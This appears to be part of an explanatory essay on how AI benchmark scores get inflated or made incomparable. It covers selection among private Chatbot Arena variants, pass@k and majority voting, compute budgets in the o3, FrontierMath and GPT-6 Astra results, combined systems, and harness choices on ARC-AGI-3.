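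### The claim of 100 points

In its main text, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. This number, the paper's most quoted, comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of imaginary variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and recorded the highest.

The revised paper is inconsistent about this result. Its main text still gives a gain of 100 points from ten variants, but an appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants for the same graph. The first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. The 50-point gain is probably the correction, and the 100-point gain a leftover from the first version.

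Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. This is correct, because doubling the spread in the formula doubles the gain, whatever happens on Arena. The simulation shows how selection works, but it can't be used to measure how much any developer gained.

In the simulation, ten nearly identical variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 10 points. This doesn't support The Decoder's report that ten entries could add around 100 points even if the versions hardly differed.

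### Where Arena and its critics disagree

Arena's team simulated identical submissions, starting from real Arena data, and estimated the effect of luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for the same case, so the two sides' estimates are close when a score has that many votes.

Luck matters more when each variant gets fewer votes. After 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 25 points by luck. The intervals Arena reported for Cohere's small model suggest that its scores were even less precise.

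Arena also pointed out that the effect of luck shrinks as new visitors vote. If it pools old and new votes with equal weight, a score that is 5 points too high after 3,000 votes will on average be 2.5 points too high after 6,000 votes in total, and half a point too high after 30,000. This is a sound reply for anyone who reads the leaderboard months later, but it helps less on launch day, when the developer advertises the score and the effect of luck is largest.

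More votes won't remove the real part of the gain. Singh and colleagues centre their answer in the revised appendix on this point, arguing that the "bias" never vanishes if variants truly differ. In their slides for NeurIPS 2025, after Arena had replied, they still maintained that letting developers withdraw scores skews the leaderboard upwards.

Their arithmetic is right, but calling the whole gain a bias obscures the dispute. If a developer finds a variant that is truly 28 points better than its average candidate and releases it, customers get a better model. Arena said this helps both developers and users, writing, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

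Someone might still consider the ranking unfair, because a company whose variants are worse on average can lead by testing more of them. For example, company A's variants have an average true score of 1200 and company B's average 1215, both with a spread of 15 points. A tests 27 variants on Arena and releases the best, while B submits one without testing. A's model will have a true score of about 1228, and B's will average 1215. A therefore stays ahead even after more testing removes the luck from the scores, and a customer choosing between the two released models should prefer A's.

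But the ranking would mislead an investor who took it as evidence that A is better at building models. B's typical variant is stronger, and if B had also tested 27 variants, its best would have scored about 1243. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test privately.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on who can test private variants, which the two sides dispute. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could submit several. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024 and accepted private variants from any provider as far as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested two to three times as many unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 as for xAI or OpenAI.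 Even under that policy, a small laboratory may not have known about the option or had 27 variants to test.

The size of the real gain is also unknown. Meta and Arena have the scores that would show how much the 27 variants differed, but Singh and colleagues could not obtain them. Anyone with the scores could estimate the true variance by subtracting the variance due to noise from the measured variance. For example, if the measured variance were 265 and noise accounted for 40, the true variance would be 225, which is a standard deviation of 15.

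In its first public response, Arena wrote, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). That rule doesn't prevent selection, because a developer can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants tested and the scores of those the developer did not release.

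### When a real gain doesn't carry over

A variant can win more Arena votes without being better at a customer's work. Willison mentions that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer who picks the variant that voters like most may therefore be selecting for formatting and length as much as for knowledge or skill.

How much of the winner's advantage carries over depends on the correlation between the variants' true Arena scores and their quality for the customer. In the example with 27 variants, the winner's real advantage of 28 points is about 1.8 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.3, the customer should expect an advantage of about 0.55 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.8). The customer should expect no advantage if the correlation is zero, and a worse variant than average if it is negative.

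Singh and colleagues looked for evidence of such a gap by training models on Arena data. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of further training. Arena examples made up 0% of the training mix for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third.

They then tested all three on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected from its visitors' questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. The researchers also tested all three on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

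| Training examples from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score hardly changed. The "112%" gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the win rate.

Arena objected that the experiment did not measure performance on its leaderboard. ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings.

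That correlation is weaker support than it looks because it describes models that were not trained as the experiment's models were. A copy that has learned to produce answers GPT-4o prefers might not do equally well with human voters. This matters because if people had voted as GPT-4o did, the change in win rate would amount to about 200 Arena points, several times the gain from selecting among 27 variants in the example. The experiment gives good evidence that training on Arena data can raise one score without raising another, but it doesn't show how many Arena points a developer would gain.

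Arena's prompts also repeat, which could give developers with access to them an advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Private variants help a developer collect more prompts. When the researchers used three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Testing many variants can therefore raise later scores as well as the current one.

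In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's team said that if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". A company building a general chatbot might reasonably agree, but a hospital choosing software to summarise patient records would need a test closer to that job.

### What Arena's rules require now

Under Arena's public April 2026 policy, every developer may test multiple private variants, as system capacity allows. Each variant gets its own anonymous label. Arena collects votes until the score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, then shares the result privately with the developer and removes the variant. The developer can withdraw a variant early.

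The rules are stricter for public models. Once testing begins, nobody can pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. A developer can therefore hide a poor result only if it came before release.

Arena now applies the "preliminary" label to every model that went through anonymous testing. In 2025 it had promised such a label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and said it would remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The wider coverage is an improvement, but the 2026 policy no longer gives the number of fresh votes needed to remove the label.

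The policy doesn't require Arena or the developer to disclose how many variants they tested or how the others scored. A reader sees the same "preliminary" label whether the developer tried two variants or forty. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, with a true spread of 15 points, the best of two variants would score about 4 points too high through luck, and the best of 27 about 13 points too high.

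Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and limiting the number of variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time for each provider. With three variants instead of 27, the expected gain in the 3,000-vote example would fall from 33 points to about 14. However, a limit on simultaneous tests would be easy to get round if a developer could test three variants one month and three more the next.

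### Random seeds and prompts

The same formula applies to ordinary benchmarks. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and changing it can change a score in two different ways.

A seed used when the model writes its answers affects only that run. The model stays the same, so the true spread is zero and any gain from picking the best seed is luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average. The developer could report the mean of the ten runs instead, which would have a standard error of only about 0.6 points. (Choosing the best complete run is also different from pass@k, which can combine successes from several attempts.)

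Changing the training seed produces a different model. Singh and colleagues list training seeds, data and training settings among the reasons variants truly differ. A developer that trains ten models with different seeds and releases the best can fairly report that model's score after testing the model again. But it can't use that model to show that its new training method beats a rival method tried with only one seed. To show that, it should train several models with each method and compare their average scores.

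The gain from choosing the best prompt is usually part real and part luck. If ten prompts have a true spread of 1 point and the noise in each score is 2 points, the highest-scoring prompt will appear about 3.4 points better than average, but only 0.7 points of that will be real. Luck makes up 80% of this gain, compared with 15% in the Arena example. A developer can therefore gain a few points by trying prompts even if it finds almost nothing useful.

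These choices also multiply. If a developer tries five variants with four prompts and five answer seeds each, it has 100 scores to choose from, although it can truthfully say it tested only five variants. If all the combinations are equally good and the noise is 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high. Readers therefore need to know how many scores the developer could have published.

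Retesting the winner with a new seed removes only some of this luck. A prompt may happen to suit the particular questions in a benchmark, and it will keep that advantage whenever the developer reruns them. Setting aside separate questions for the final score, as the International Network advises, removes that advantage too.

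## Comparing attempts, computing budgets and combined systems

A developer that tests one variant with one prompt can still raise the model's score by letting it answer each question several times. The developer must then combine the answers into one result, and some common methods for this require the answer key, which a customer doesn't have.

### Four ways to score repeated answers

Pass@1 counts a single attempt at each task, while pass@k counts a success in any of k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

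pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 30% chance on every task has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A model with a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest also has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@5 is half of 1 − 0.4^5, or about 49%. Converting a pass@1 score into a pass@5 score therefore requires knowing how the model's chances vary between tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can move the two measures in opposite directions.

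Evaluators usually run more than k attempts and average over every possible group of k. If c of n attempts at a task are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For example, 10 attempts contain 252 groups of five. If three attempts were right, 21 of those groups contain no right answer, so the estimate for that task is 231/252, or 92%. Putting 3/10 into the first formula would give 83%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

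Majority voting submits the most common of k answers. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, at least three of five answers will be right 68% of the time, so five-way voting raises its chance to 68%. If its chance is 40%, voting lowers it to 32%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model tends to get right and hurts on those it tends to get wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of these 60% and 40% questions would score 50% with or without voting. When wrong answers can take many forms, as in most mathematics problems, the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

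The last method uses a checker, which may be a program or another model, to pick one of the k answers. Researchers often call this "best-of-N" too, but here the checker chooses among answers to one question, not among the benchmark scores of several variants.

| Method | Can a user reproduce it without knowing the answer? |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | Yes, by asking once |
| pass@k | Only with a reliable way to recognise a right answer |
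| Majority voting | Yes, at about k times the cost, if answers can be compared |
| Choice by a checker | Yes, if the checker works without the answer key |

Pass@k is particularly misleading on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among four options has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%.

### What a user can recover from many attempts

Pass@k can be much higher than the share of problems for which a system can pick out a right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B attempt 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried choosing a final answer by voting or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). Over the same range, the biggest improvement with either method was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems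 answered correctly. Right answers to the hardest problems were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model didn't pick them out reliably.

Brown and colleagues' result on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair problems, looks more useful. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The researchers treat the gain as real because unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, can automatically identify the successful repairs.

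That argument holds for a user who already has suitable tests. But SWE-bench grades repairs with tests that came with the original human fix, and someone with a new bug usually has no such tests. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests also gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same repair, so a model with 250 attempts had more chances to pass by luck.

A checker's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept 90 right ones and 45 wrong ones. A third of the accepted answers would be wrong, so a user who submits the first accepted answer can succeed at most 67% of the time. With five attempts, the user would succeed 34% of the time, fairly close to the pass@5 of 41%. With 50 attempts, the user would reach the 67% limit, while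 pass@50 would be over 99%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that an imperfect checker lowers performance only slightly on small budgets but limits how high it can go on large ones. Running the checker several times on the same answer may not help, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

### More attempts on hard mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, mostly private mathematics problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted 290 of these problems 32 times each, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attempted them 16 times each.

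| Attempts per problem | GPT-5, pass@k | ChatGPT Agent, pass@k |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

GPT-5 leads with one attempt per problem and ChatGPT Agent leads with 16, so a developer could determine which model wins by choosing the number of attempts. ChatGPT Agent could also search the web. If GPT-5 had a 29% chance on every problem, its pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) would be almost 100%. The actual figure was 46%, which shows that it solved some problems often and had little or no chance on many others. The researcher then gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none.

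Epoch AI recommends the 29% figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems. It also reports that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run, a figure that may help forecast what later models will solve reliably. Presenting 57% as any single model's score would be wrong.

The amount of computing allowed within one attempt also matters. GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% when Epoch AI later raised the limit tenfold. It had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of problems, so variation between runs probably explains part of the difference.

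### Unlike comparisons at two launches

When Google launched Gemini in 2023, it compared the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. According to Leech and colleagues, Gemini's score came from a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4 Turbo's was a "5-shot" score. "5-shot" means that the prompt includes five solved examples and the model answers once, though a hurried reader could easily take it to mean five attempts.

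Leech and colleagues call this a form of nerfing. Google could have published a fair comparison by using either one answer from each model or a vote over 32 answers from each.

A similar dispute followed xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's chart for a mathematics contest included Grok 3 scores based on the most common of 64 answers, a method often labelled "cons@64", for consensus. OpenAI employees objected that the chart gave no such score for their o3-mini-high, which scored higher than Grok 3 on single answers.

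Comparisons with people can also give one side more attempts. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average score of eight human teams but not their combined score, which counted a problem as solved if any team solved it. The combined score is in effect a human pass@8, so a fair comparison would give the model eight attempts too.

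### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the preview and released versions on the same semi-private set of 100 tasks. It published the preview results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the later results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

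| Version | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---:|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |

The two preview rows show how quickly extra computing can become expensive. ARC Prize's revised estimates are $26 per task with six samples and $4,560 with 1,024. On those figures, each task solved in the cheaper run cost about $35, and each of the roughly 12 extra tasks solved in the larger run cost about $38,000. By comparison, ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task.

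The fall from 75.7% to 53% has several possible causes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, but did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI. The released model could also take images as input. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the fall.

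ARC Prize disclosed the sample counts, the costs and the training on ARC-AGI tasks from the start, so its December page did not mislead careful readers. The risk was that people would remember 87.5% as the score of "o3" and expect the same from the product with that name.

ARC Prize also declined to publish the released model's 82% score at high effort. That score covered only the 37 of 100 tasks for which the model returned answers. The tasks that came back first tended to be easier, so the sample favored the model. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. At medium effort, where the model returned 93 answers, ARC Prize did count the other seven as wrong.

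A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model in April. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's result, so both ends of the range were public. Epoch AI cautioned that its setup probably differed from OpenAI's and that it had used an updated set of problems.

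Neither o3 score is comparable with current FrontierMath results. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) now limits models to one million tokens per problem.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a newer Epoch AI benchmark, shows how an evaluator can report both a fixed-budget score and the results of a longer search. It contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Because Lean checks proofs without an answer key, a mathematician could keep making attempts and know when one had worked.

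Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

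| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The score of two shows what a user can expect from a single attempt at $300, and it can be compared fairly with the other four models' scores. The total of five is better evidence of what Astra can do at all, which matters to a mathematician willing to pay more or to someone forecasting the next model. It doesn't show that Astra beats the other models five to nil, because they did not get the extra attempts.

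The repeated attempts also show how reliable each success was. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, so its score of two was not due to luck. It solved 548 and 571 only once in three attempts each. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each. Even with far more spending, Astra solved only a small share of the list.

Conjecture 1 shows how strictly an evaluator has to apply a budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and found that Astra had disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run for $405, so they excluded the result. Including it would have raised the score from two to three.

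They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect. Astra had access to a display of its remaining budget, which still showed about $140 when it had really spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

The prices in the table cover successful attempts only, so the $47 for solving conjecture 74 leaves out all the money spent on failures. Dividing total spending by the number of conjectures solved gives about $10,000 each for the benchmark run and $44,000 each across all attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi similarly notes that a full account would add the cost of failed attempts to a $2,000 figure for an earlier set of Astra results.

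By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), labels each solution as coming from a benchmark run, another attempt by Epoch AI or outside work, and only benchmark runs count towards a model's score.

### Systems that combine models

Extra attempts can also come from different models. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by Willison, GPT-5 and an unnamed experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit.

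GPT-5 wrote correct solutions to 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest, so the two models achieved the perfect result together. The experimental model also chose which solutions to submit, so GPT-5 did not score 11 on its own. GPT-5 might have submitted some wrong answers if it had chosen for itself, and its customers could not use the experimental model to choose for them.

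The system's first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and its ninth submission solved the hardest one. Human teams may resubmit too, so the result was fair under the contest's rules, but a pass@1 score would have been 11 out of 12. The number of submissions is a poor measure of how much computing the system used, since the models may have written many more solutions than they submitted.

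Johan Land's system for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles divides the work similarly. Several generators propose solutions using text, code, images or extended reasoning, and a judge then compares the full records of their work and selects an answer. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Land describes this as "a systems-level composition", which rightly presents the result as that of a system.

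ARC Prize drew the same distinction in its review of 2025. It listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the top "commercial model", at 37.6% for $2.20 per task, and separately listed the top "refinement solution", a system that an outside team had built on Gemini 3 Pro. Who ran the test also matters. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize verifies results on the semi-private sets, but scores on the public sets are self-reported.

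The pass@k problem also arises with combined systems. A developer can count a task as solved if any model in the system solved it, but in real use the system has to pick a model or an answer. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) gives a formula for how much a system that picks one model for each task loses compared with perfect choice. The loss equals the share of tasks on which some models are good enough and others are not, multiplied by how often the system picks a bad one on those tasks. If the models differ in this way on 20% of tasks and the system picks a bad one on 30% of those, it loses 6 percentage points.

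A developer may credit a combined system's score to one model if that model produced, checked and selected all the answers and the developer states the number of attempts, as in "Model A, majority vote over 32 answers". If a second model contributed, the score should be credited to the whole system, unless a rerun without the second model gives the same score on the same computing budget.

That rerun also shows whether combining models was worthwhile. Suppose model A scores 60% alone, and a system of A and B scores 70% using five times as much computing. If A scores 67% by taking a vote among five of its own answers, the extra computing accounts for 7 of the 10 points, and adding B accounts for at most 3.

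### Reporting score against cost

ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of its results after the December 2024 test of o3. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. It shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The 1,024-sample o3 run cost an estimated $456,000, far over that limit.

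A curve like this makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison. Consider two models with these invented scores:

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | 50% | 45% |
| $5 | 58% | 60% |
| $25 | 62% | 70% |

A's developer could claim the lead by comparing A's score of 62% at $25 with B's score of 60% at $5. At equal budgets, A is ahead by 5 points at $1 and behind by 8 points at $25. Neither model is better at every budget, so a customer should use the row that matches their planned spending.

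Evaluators must also decide what to hold equal. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek's cheap model five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite problem, for $10.80 in total, and it solved 29.62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% with one attempt each, for $51. A rule of equal attempts would have ruled out this comparison, although the cheaper model spent about a fifth as much. (The DeepSeek result again relies on the benchmark's tests to recognise a correct repair.)

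Comparisons at equal spending are usually the most useful to customers, but prices change, and developers may not have published them by the time of the test. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates for the o3 preview, and Epoch AI had to recalculate Astra's. Evaluators should also record the number of tokens so that others can calculate the cost at new prices.

A published score should come with:

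- the number of attempts per task and the rule for choosing the final answer
- the reasoning effort and any limit on tokens, time or money
- the average cost per task, including failed attempts and the work of any checker
- every model that wrote, checked or selected answers
- the number of tasks without an answer and how the evaluator scored them

If the developer can make only one comparison with a rival, pass@1 at a stated budget is the easiest for a customer to reproduce. If it also wants to show what its model can do with more computing, it can add a second score, as Epoch AI did for Astra, and label it separately.

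## Choosing the software around the model

A model can score very differently on two tests that allow the same number of attempts and the same budget, because the harness controls what information the model has for each decision. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with one harness and 98.0% with another at the same reasoning effort.

### What a harness does at each step

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small computer game without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, then complete a series of levels. A turn has four steps.

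1. The harness sends the model a short system prompt, a record of earlier turns and the current screen, which is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells.
2. The model reasons privately and then writes a visible reply that names one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell.
3. The harness finds the action in the reply and passes it to the game. If the model sends an invalid structured reply, the harness asks again, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*.
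4. The game returns a new screen, and the harness adds the turn to its record.

The model itself keeps no information from one turn to the next. If the harness leaves something out of the next request, even a plan the model wrote, the model no longer has it.

The harness also determines which tools the model has. ARC Prize gives models none by default. A coding harness usually lets the model run commands, search files, and save notes outside the conversation that it can read later.

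After many turns, the record outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness can then drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. It can also prompt the model to repeat important facts in its replies so they stay in the recent part of the record.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested when dropping old turns hurts performance. In a set of artificial tasks, gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was given a fact early on and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full record, it chose correctly in all 200 episodes. With only the most recent 24,000 tokens, it still chose correctly every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time if it couldn't. A small Claude model showed the same pattern.

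The harm depends on the task. A coding agent can usually reopen a file, but a model that worked out a game's rule 100 turns ago has nowhere to look that rule up.

Dropping old turns didn't save money either. With gpt-6-luna, the shortened record used fewer tokens but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as the full one. Providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and removing the oldest turns changes that beginning.

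### Retained reasoning and compaction

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 followed very low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. After studying 160 replays and reasoning traces, ARC Prize attributed the low scores to the models themselves. It found that the models could beat a level without learning how the game worked, and that GPT-5.5 struggled to turn its observations into a theory.

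OpenAI gave a different explanation in July 2026, after its newer GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

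OpenAI reran the games with two changes:

- **Retained reasoning** keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The harness sends the identifier of the previous response with each request, and OpenAI's service restores the earlier reasoning.
- **Compaction** replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, and the model continues from there.

The two settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the 25 public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The 7.8% came from a different set of 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' services during testing. Comparing it with the 38.3% would therefore make the gain look fivefold.

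These percentages measure how efficiently a model completes levels, not the share of games it wins. For each level the model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

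OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two changes. Lencevicius separated their effects using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The model's scores with ARC Prize's two current harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, differed by 63 points on those games. Lencevicius switched components one at a time to measure how much of that gap each combination recovered.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Retained reasoning | Share of the gap recovered |
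|---|---|---|---:|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 0% |
| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 100% |

Adding one sentence that invited the model to take notes doubled the gain from summaries, and the two together produced most of the Provider Adapter's gain. This suggests that good notes can largely replace retained reasoning. But each combination had only one counted run per game, so the exact proportions could easily change in a repeat.

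### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and published the results on 3 September 2026. The Standard harness keeps the screens and the model's visible replies, and drops the oldest turns when space runs out. The Provider Adapter uses the features each provider designed for long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

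| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

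Astra's worst result on the Provider Adapter, with reasoning effort set to none, beat its best on the Standard harness by 34 points and cost about $2,600 less. For this model and benchmark, raising the reasoning effort could not make up for the weaker harness.

How much effort matters depends on the harness. Astra's scores varied by 45.2 points across effort levels on the Standard harness, but by only 3.2 on the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter range is small partly because those scores were already close to 100%. On harder games, more effort might help with the Provider Adapter too.

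Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off does more of its planning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. Chance could also have played a part, since ARC Prize says in its *Official Testing Policy* that it uses a single run and doesn't average scores. The policy also limits a run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more.

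The exact 99.9% is also less meaningful because it is the highest of six similar scores, each from a single run. The Next Web reports that a draft of OpenAI's launch post gave 98.6%, which matches the result at max effort, and the live post gave 99.99%. Choosing the best effort setting added little to the score here, far less than choosing the harness did.

### Should every model use the same harness?

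ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the more useful score. ARC Prize argues that a minimal shared interface makes comparisons between providers fair. The Standard harness gives every model all the information it needs to solve the games, and the model has to decide what to write down. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, because they match real use.

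A shared harness prevents each developer from building special software for the test, but it can still favour some models. OpenAI trains its models to plan in private reasoning that stays in the conversation. If a harness keeps only the visible replies, a model that writes its plans in those replies has an advantage over one that plans privately. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash make this objection more plausible, because they depended so much on whether the model was keeping notes.

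OpenAI's models may have had a further disadvantage in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of API for them, without features that the Claude API already offered. If it did, part of Claude Opus 5's lead over Sol (30.2% against 7.8%) came from the API rather than the model. OpenAI's tests can't show how large that part was, because they didn't include Opus 5 with Anthropic's equivalent settings.

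On the other hand, the Standard harness doesn't make the games impossible. Astra reached 62.7% with it by writing compact notes about objects, rules and unfinished plans. Keeping good notes with limited memory is a real skill, but people who use ChatGPT depend on it less because the system retains the reasoning.

OpenAI's position is strongest for customers who use the same settings. OpenAI advises developers to move from its older Chat Completions API to the Responses API, but customers whose software still uses the older API shouldn't expect the higher score. Retained reasoning also makes the result harder to audit, because ARC Prize can't see what the model carries from one turn to the next.

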